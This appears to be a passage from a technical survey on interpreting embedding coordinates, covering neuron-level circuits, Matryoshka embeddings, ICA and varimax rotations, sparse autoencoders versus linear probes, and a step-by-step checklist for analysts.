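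Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are useful units for explaining a model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". They then kept a small set of units active, set the rest to their average values, and checked how much of the preference survived. They needed about a hundredth as many neurons as coordinates of the block's output, just after W_out. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, which is close to the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed. The sentences followed simple templates, and a neuron that matters for verb agreement may also respond to unrelated things. The result also doesn't extend to a finished sentence embedding, whose coordinates, unlike neurons, normally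 have no non-linearity acting on them.

Matryoshka embeddings, named after Russian nesting dolls, have special axes for a different reason. Developers train them so that the first coordinates work as an embedding on their own. *MIC* (2026) describes the method, which applies the contrastive loss to several prefixes at once:

L = Σₘ L_contrastive(first m coordinates)

where m might be 64, 128, 256 and the full length. Rotating the whole embedding moves information out of the prefixes and changes the loss. But rotating only the first 64 coordinates among themselves, or only coordinates 65 to 128, leaves the lengths and dot products in every prefix unchanged. The loss therefore gives meaning to blocks of coordinates, not to single coordinates within a block.

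Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the blocks of coordinates are ordered by how much information they contain, as *SpecMRL* (2026) points out. Prefixes can still work very well. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports that the first 256 of 2,048 coordinates kept 98.7 percent of its model's performance on image and video tasks, though retrieval suffered more with 64 or 128. Since a random half of an ordinary embedding also works well, a prefix should be compared with other sets of the same number of coordinates. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) used shuffled and reversed coordinates as controls and found that prefixes in three encoders track the levels of a taxonomy of concepts.

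### Rotating to readable axes

If the original axes aren't special, an analyst can choose better ones. This is simple with labels, because any direction that a probe finds can become the first axis of a rotated space. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) compares three methods for doing this to word vectors.

Without labels, the analyst needs a criterion for a good rotation. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) scores an axis by whether words with large values on it have similar vectors. For axis k, the score is

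Σᵢⱼ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where wᵢₖ is word i's value on the axis. Adding up the scores of all the axes gives Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², which no rotation can change. By this measure, a rotation can make some axes more readable only by making others less so.

Other criteria favour axes on which most values are small and a few are large. Varimax, long used in factor analysis, maximises the variance of the squared entries. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) proves that rotating principal components in this way recovers the underlying factors if they are independent and have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

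Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the same property. The analyst first centres and whitens the embeddings. Their coordinates then stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so correlations can't help to choose one. ICA instead looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. It can do this because mixtures of independent quantities have distributions closer to normal than the quantities themselves.

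Suppose two independent properties each have variance 1 and a kurtosis of 9, now measured across words on one axis instead of across the coordinates of one embedding. Along a direction at angle θ from the first property's axis, the kurtosis is

3 + 6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This is 9 along either property's axis and 6 halfway between them, so searching for high kurtosis finds the properties. A simple version of FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts with a random direction w and repeatedly replaces it with

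mean of (w · z)³ z − 3w

rescaled to length 1, where the mean runs over the whitened embeddings z. Once w settles, the algorithm searches for the next direction at right angles to those already found. If the properties were normally distributed, the kurtosis would be 3 at every angle and the search would have nothing to follow.

The analyst then names each axis after the words with the largest values on it. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), "ferrari" has large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, so *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), which applies ICA to image tokens inside a language model, checks both ends of each axis before naming it.

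Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, used such axes to explain individual cosines. After ICA, the GloVe vectors for "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485. Their values on the "spectrum" axis are 0.535 and 0.554, so that axis contributes their product, 0.296, or 61 percent of the total. The chemistry axis is next, with 0.030. Whitened principal components give the same total but spread it over many axes that are hard to interpret. The explanation applies to the cosine after whitening, which can differ from the cosine of the original embeddings.

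Yamagiwa and colleagues also test whether a word's value on an axis is larger than chance would produce, assuming the values are normally distributed with variance 1/d. The value of "light" on a boxing axis passes this test, presumably because of weight classes. The test can show that a value is unusually large, but not that the axis is named correctly. Separate ICA runs on GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia produced more than 100 axes with shared meanings, which is better evidence that the axes are not arbitrary.

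### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A rotation can provide only as many axes as the embedding has coordinates, while a model may store more concepts than that. A sparse autoencoder computes a longer list of features,

f = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c)

and reconstructs h as W_dec f + b. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at zero for any given input. Single features are reasonable units to examine because σ acts on each one separately.

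To build a classifier from these features, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) ranks them by the gap between their class averages, keeps the top k and fits a linear probe to those. Analysts rank raw coordinates in the same way, but these axes were designed for the purpose.

Sparse autoencoder features usually do no better than ordinary linear probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others on Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers that pooled sparse features over several tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when ordinary probes could also pool across tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial hidden states whose true features are known. It scores each method by F1, which is 1 when a method finds every case without false alarms. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the most frequent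 features, and the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Only the probes were trained with the correct labels, so the gap reflects that advantage as well as what the autoencoders missed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions whose decoder matrix W_dec was partly or wholly frozen at random values.

| Decoder | Variance explained | Accuracy, best feature | Accuracy, best five features |
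|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80.5% | 76.6% | 87.4% |
| Partly frozen | 69.9% | 75.2% | 84.8% |
| Frozen | 26.8% | 70.9% | 77.9% |

An autoencoder has thousands of features, so some will match a concept by chance. A feature that predicts a concept well is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own units.

Sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has labelled. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), an autoencoder separated two kinds of detector activity that a principal component had combined. But for one property that the researchers had labelled, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.925, while no single autoencoder feature passed their validation tests.

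### Choosing between coordinates and directions

An analyst with a new set of embeddings can decide between these methods as follows:

1. Find out how the numbers were produced. Named columns and neurons just after a non-linearity can be analysed one by one. Matryoshka embeddings should be cut only at the lengths used in training. It is also worth checking whether someone has rotated the model to compress it, as *QuaRot* (2024) does, because its coordinates will then differ from the original model's even though its output is the same.
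2. For other embeddings, compute the kurtosis of individual vectors before and after a random rotation. Examine any outlier coordinates for links to token frequency, punctuation, position and text length.
3. Run the random-rotation control for the concept of interest, with and without the outliers. High kurtosis can't replace this step, because it doesn't depend on the concept.
4. If the original axes do clearly better, rank the coordinates with an L1-penalised probe or a forest and test the top ones on new data. To find out whether the model uses them, change their values and compare the effect with that of equally large changes along random directions.
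5. If the original axes do no better and labels are available, fit a linear probe to classify texts, or use the difference in means to estimate how the concept moves the embedding.
6. If there are no labels, try ICA first, since it keeps all the information and has few settings. Use a sparse autoencoder if there are probably more concepts than coordinates. In either case, label some texts for the most interesting axes and compare each axis with a probe trained on those labels.
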